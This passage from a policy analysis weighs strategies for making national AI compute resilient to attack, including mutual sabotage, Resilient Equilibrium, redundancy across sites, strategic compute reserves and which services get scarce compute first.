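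Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that this chain of events slows AI development by at least six months. The probabilities are personal judgments, and the second looks high for physical attacks because a single strike delayed progress so little in the simulation.

Delaney then draws up two opposing lists of policies. Someone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race should want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and security below SL5, so that rivals can see what is happening. Someone who prefers the American race should want hardened data centers, training spread over many sites and a firm promise of retaliation. The choice between the lists depends on three questions that comparing the costs of hardening and backups can't settle: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe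 without a slowdown, and whether it would be good or bad to share the future with China.

Protecting ordinary services is much less disputed. Karl Mueller observes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to other countries. A hospital's backup server is an example. A large reserve of AI chips is less clearly harmless because its owner could switch it to research. Spreading the reserve across small sites without fast links between them would make it poorly suited to pre-training, but it could still run AI research assistants.

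### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies more resilient. Part of this resilience is making a disarming first strike on the American AI industry impossible, through methods such as dispersing, concealing, defending and hardening facilities and adding redundancy. Mazarr also wants society to prepare for disaster recovery and for working in "degraded modes", with only some of its usual systems.

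The proposal depends on a prediction that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly. If AI improves first in programming, then in parts of biology and only later in military planning, there is no single week when a rival has its last chance to act. Mazarr compares resilience to the forces that could survive a nuclear first strike in the Cold War. Each side knew that the other could still retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first.

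The comparison works better for retaliation than for AI. A country can retaliate with submarines and missiles even if it has lost every data center. The AI industry's own resilience can discourage an attack only if enough of the industry would survive that the attacker would gain little. Mazarr gives no figure for how much would have to survive.

Concealment also conflicts with other parts of the plan. Hiding American facilities makes them harder to attack, but if China does the same, American intelligence learns less about Chinese progress. Reassurance also becomes harder, because each side would have to trust promises about sites it cannot find. Dispersal and spare capacity avoid most of this problem because they work even if the rival knows where every facility is.

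Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues identifies practical difficulties with protection. A country has to spend most of the money for protection in advance, whereas a threat of retaliation is expensive mainly if the country has to carry it out. An attacker can choose whatever remains weak, so protecting all but one part of a system may achieve little. Reducing the chance of success also deters an attacker only if attacking is expensive, and some attacks on AI cost so little that a rival might try them even if they would probably fail.

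But Mueller also gives a strong reason to prefer resilience to deliberate vulnerability. In a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, regardless of its views on superintelligence. In such a war, a developer would gain nothing from having left its data centers exposed to reassure China.

### AGI Rideout

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible. They do not offer a plan for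 winning the race or slowing it down.

This aim gives national capacity and skilled staff priority over any one training run. A government could accept losing its leading run if it could still defend itself and train another model later. A large loss of compute would be unacceptable even if all the weights were safe, because it would leave the government few options. The aim also suits a planner who is unsure how fast AI will advance, since it does not depend on reaching a milestone by a particular date.

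RAND researchers apply similar reasoning to accidents and misuse. They argue that AI's value to a country depends on its benefits minus the damage and disruption it causes. A country with slightly weaker models could therefore do better over ten years than one whose services keep failing.

### Continuity of compute

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) makes the strongest case for protecting services. It defines continuity of compute as keeping AI data centers operational through attacks and accidental failures. More than 90 percent of US federal workers use AI or plan to, and about 60 percent of critical infrastructure operators have adopted it. The federal government has more than 440 "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. Other systems manage logistics, detect cyber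 intrusions, or support emergency response, transport, banking and health care.

These figures show that AI is widely used, but they don't show how many services would stop without it. An office worker who uses AI to draft letters can write them without it for a month. The 440 high-impact uses are a better starting point, though a decision about a benefit claim can usually wait longer than a request for an ambulance. A government would need to know how long each service can wait and whether staff can still do the work by hand.

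The American Security Project wants at least $500 billion more investment in AI compute by 2030 than is currently projected, plus $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. Its source for the $500 billion is a Bain & Company article on meeting AI's demand for computing power, and its source for the $2 billion is a property adviser's guide to data center prices. It doesn't calculate how much spare capacity the essential services need or say which sites the $2 billion would defend.

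At the price of the first phase of the Emirati campus, $500 billion would buy about 17 gigawatts, slightly more than the combined capacity in November 2026 of all the data centers Epoch AI tracks. Most of that capacity would go to new customers unless someone reserved it for emergencies. The defense figure looks small by comparison. In the earlier illustration, protecting a single gigawatt on the surface cost $2 billion.

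Redundancy can also cost less than the report implies. It describes a fully fault-tolerant design as one that duplicates the whole system, including the AI hardware. That is necessary with two sites, because either one must be able to carry the full load alone. With n equal sites, enough capacity to survive the loss of any one is:

required capacity = normal load × n/(n − 1)

To carry the full load after losing one site, three equal sites together need 50 percent more capacity than the normal load, and five need only 25 percent more. If an attack destroys two of the five, the other three can carry 75 percent of the normal load. A service spread this way has to keep the model, software and user data ready at every site, but it doesn't have to buy everything twice.

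FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services that government agencies use, already requires providers of high-impact systems to have enough redundancy to meet specific recovery goals. The rule does not cover commercial AI data centers, although 70 to 77 percent of critical infrastructure operators are private. A city's emergency system could therefore depend on a data center that doesn't have to meet it. The American Security Project wants the government to designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure, which would make one agency responsible for coordinating their protection and the response to emergencies.

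### Developers and governments

A developer bears the direct loss of its model and training run. If it rents the destroyed cluster, the owner bears the loss of the chips and building, but the developer still has to find another cluster. The developer therefore has good reason to keep several copies of the weights, send checkpoints elsewhere and arrange the right to use other machines, but much less reason to pay for compute that its competitors or the public would use after an attack.

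A government may not care which company's model survives. If three developers offer models that can run an emergency service, the government can tolerate losing one as long as the others can take over. But contracts with all three give little protection if the developers rent the same data centers, use the same cloud provider's login system or depend on the same grid. The government should therefore check what infrastructure each developer relies on, and test switching from one model to another before it needs to.

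A government may also want to be able to train a new model after a war, even if it has good models in storage. That requires at least one large training cluster, training data, and people who know how to use them. A government that funds only continuity of service could lose this ability and not notice until it needed a new model.

### Countries with few sites or imported chips

A country with two equal sites loses half its compute if an attack destroys one. It can reserve servers abroad for essential services, but these do not count toward its own capacity and are useless if the attack cuts its data lines. A small reserve at home, with an openly released model the country has already tested, would cover the services that must keep running until the lines are restored.

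Hardening that lets a site survive an otherwise destructive attack saves the computing the country would have lost while replacing the site. That is half a site-year if replacement would have taken six months, but four site-years if a blockade or export ban would have kept out new chips for four years. Hardening existing sites may therefore make more sense for a country that depends on imported chips than for the United States, where new capacity arrives quickly.

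A host country also needs to know who will defend and repair a foreign company's site. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what protection the US government owes private, American-linked AI infrastructure abroad, or who is liable if a crisis disrupts it. The host could negotiate priority access to surviving machines before it grants the company land and power.

Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little chance of competing. Such a country has few training runs to lose, so retaliating against its data centers would do little to deter it.

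### Who pays for spare capacity

An example shows why a developer might leave too little in reserve. A backup arrangement costs $100 million a year, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of an attack in which it would save the developer $2 billion and everyone else $6 billion. The developer's expected saving is $40 million a year, so it won't pay for the arrangement. Society's expected saving, including the developer's, is $160 million a year, so the arrangement is worth having. A public contribution of just over $60 million a year would change the developer's decision.

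In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that powerful private companies may resist such efficiency losses if they don't see the need. IFP describes the same problem with security against state-backed hackers, where a company that pays for strong protection risks falling behind. It proposes that the government make help with energy and permits conditional on meeting security requirements. Those requirements could also include off-site checkpoints and emergency capacity. Permits may be worth more to a developer than a modest subsidy, since access to power determines when most sites open.

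OpenAI wants the government to pay for compute more directly. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators under government control. Lehane compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and argued that new models arrive every few months while new compute takes much longer. OpenAI (2025) had already proposed an American AI Leadership Reserve, which would use long-term contracts to secure the compute needed to keep the country ahead in AI development.

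The 2026 proposal would let agencies run advanced models in an emergency, while the 2025 proposal would support the training of new ones. OpenAI has an interest in both, since it sells models to the government and needs compute to develop them. Its point about timing is still sound, because new sites take a long time to build.

The comparison with oil is less convincing, because stored chips soon go out of date. A better reserve would run work that can stop at short notice, such as research experiments, and the government would have a contractual right to the machines in an emergency. At the Emirati price, a reserve equal to 5 percent of the capacity Epoch AI tracks would cost about $24 billion to build, but renting out the machines for those experiments could recover part of the cost.

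Without such a contract, owners will probably put their spare machines to use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that compute shortages already force the company and its competitors to limit products and delay features, SpaceDaily reported. The American Security Project puts overall data center availability at 1 percent.

### Who gets scarce compute first

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its essential services need 5 of them. The next table shows how much of the surviving compute those services would use if they were supplied first.

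| National compute destroyed | Units left | Share needed by essential services |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% |
| 50% | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 20 | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 95% | 5 | 100% |

After a moderate loss, giving essential services priority takes little computing away from other users. After a 90 percent loss, the government has to choose between these services and its leading AI project. If it gave the project 90 percent of what survived, as in the simulation, one unit would remain for everything else. Essential services could run on that unit only if they switched to models that needed a fifth of the computing, or stopped most of their work. Mazarr's preparation for degraded modes would help here, because engineers could test the smaller models in peacetime.

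Cyberdefense and damage assessment could also need several times their usual compute during a war, just as supply falls. A government should therefore set priorities by service and by how long each can wait, and review them as the emergency changes. Shares of compute fixed before the war could leave a hospital short while an agency holds machines it no longer needs.

Some government work cannot run on just any chips that survive an attack. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that shortages of classified compute already delay or end AI adoption projects. An agency with classified data needs approved machines and staff with security clearances. A few secure servers reserved in advance could be more useful to such an agency than a claim on a large commercial cluster.

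### When saved models lose their value

A finished model can keep a service running long after better ones exist. An emergency service may even be better off with an old model whose mistakes its staff understand than with a new one. But a model loses its competitive value much sooner. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. If that gap held, the world's best model on the day of an attack would give its owner no lead over China six months later.

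A trained model also becomes quicker to replace over time. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 100 days to train would take 33 days on the same cluster a year later and 11 days after two years. The owner of a surviving copy can still skip the retraining and use the model at once.

An unfinished run can lose its value completely. After a long enough pause, a developer could reach the same ability sooner by starting again with better methods than by finishing the old run. For a 100-day run with r days left, this happens after a pause of:

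years = log(100/r) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Day of the attack | Days left | Pause, 3-fold yearly gain | Pause, 10-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 90 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Day 60 | 40 | 10 months | 5 months |
| Day 90 | 10 | 25 months | 12 months |

The calculation assumes that the old run cannot use any of the new methods. Developers could add many improvements to data and later stages of training partway through a run, which would keep the checkpoint useful for longer. A war might also slow research or stop developers from sharing it. Even so, a checkpoint from early in a run is of little use unless the developer can find another cluster within weeks.

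### A brief local attack

In a country with many sites, a small attack on one of them is mainly a problem for the developer. A copy stored far away preserves the weights, and national capacity falls by a few percent. Only a training run using the site may suffer badly.

Essential services can fail even if the weights survive. An archive that takes two days to restore meets the goal of preserving the weights but doesn't help an ambulance dispatcher on the afternoon of the attack. The service needs a second site that is already running the model and has room for the extra requests. For a country with only one or two sites, the same attack is a national emergency, and help from abroad may be the only quick remedy.

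### A long war

In a long war, national capacity matters most. The attacker can strike again during repairs, and a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, could also cut off new chips. Old weights remain useful for essential work, but they can't run without powered machines. A training run may not be worth saving. If the developer can't resume it within a year, it may do better to preserve its data, methods and staff and train a new model when enough compute becomes available.

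A government would then have good reason to divide its chips among several protected grids, even if that slowed its best project. It would also have to update its reserve of models. A model stored on the first day may still translate well three years later, but it could be dangerously outdated for cyberdefense if the enemy has kept training.

### A close race

When two countries are within months of superintelligence, a surviving archive of weights does not guarantee that the leader stays ahead. Suppose an attack delays the leader's training run by 40 days, as in the ten-site example. A country with a six-month lead would still be almost five months ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind. Replacement machines and fast recovery therefore matter far more in this situation than in a brief attack on a country with a secure lead.

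How much those 40 days matter depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 40-day delay leaves the country with about 22 percent less than it had planned. If faster AI research raised that growth to tenfold a month, the same delay would leave it with 95 percent less. Hendrycks and Khoja's fear of a sudden leap depends on something like the faster case, while Mazarr's proposal is much more convincing in the slower one.

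Lawfare gives a reason to doubt that a short lead is decisive, however fast AI advances. Weapons technology has historically spread to other countries able to build it, and AI may spread even faster because digital technology is easier to copy. If so, a government should not give up its hospitals' computing power to save a few weeks on a training run.

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a few weeks could be decisive, but those weeks would also be the most dangerous time to protect the project. A rival that sees crews fortifying a frontier campus may decide to attack before they finish. Spare capacity that a country built years earlier, for ordinary services and research, would give the rival no such deadline.
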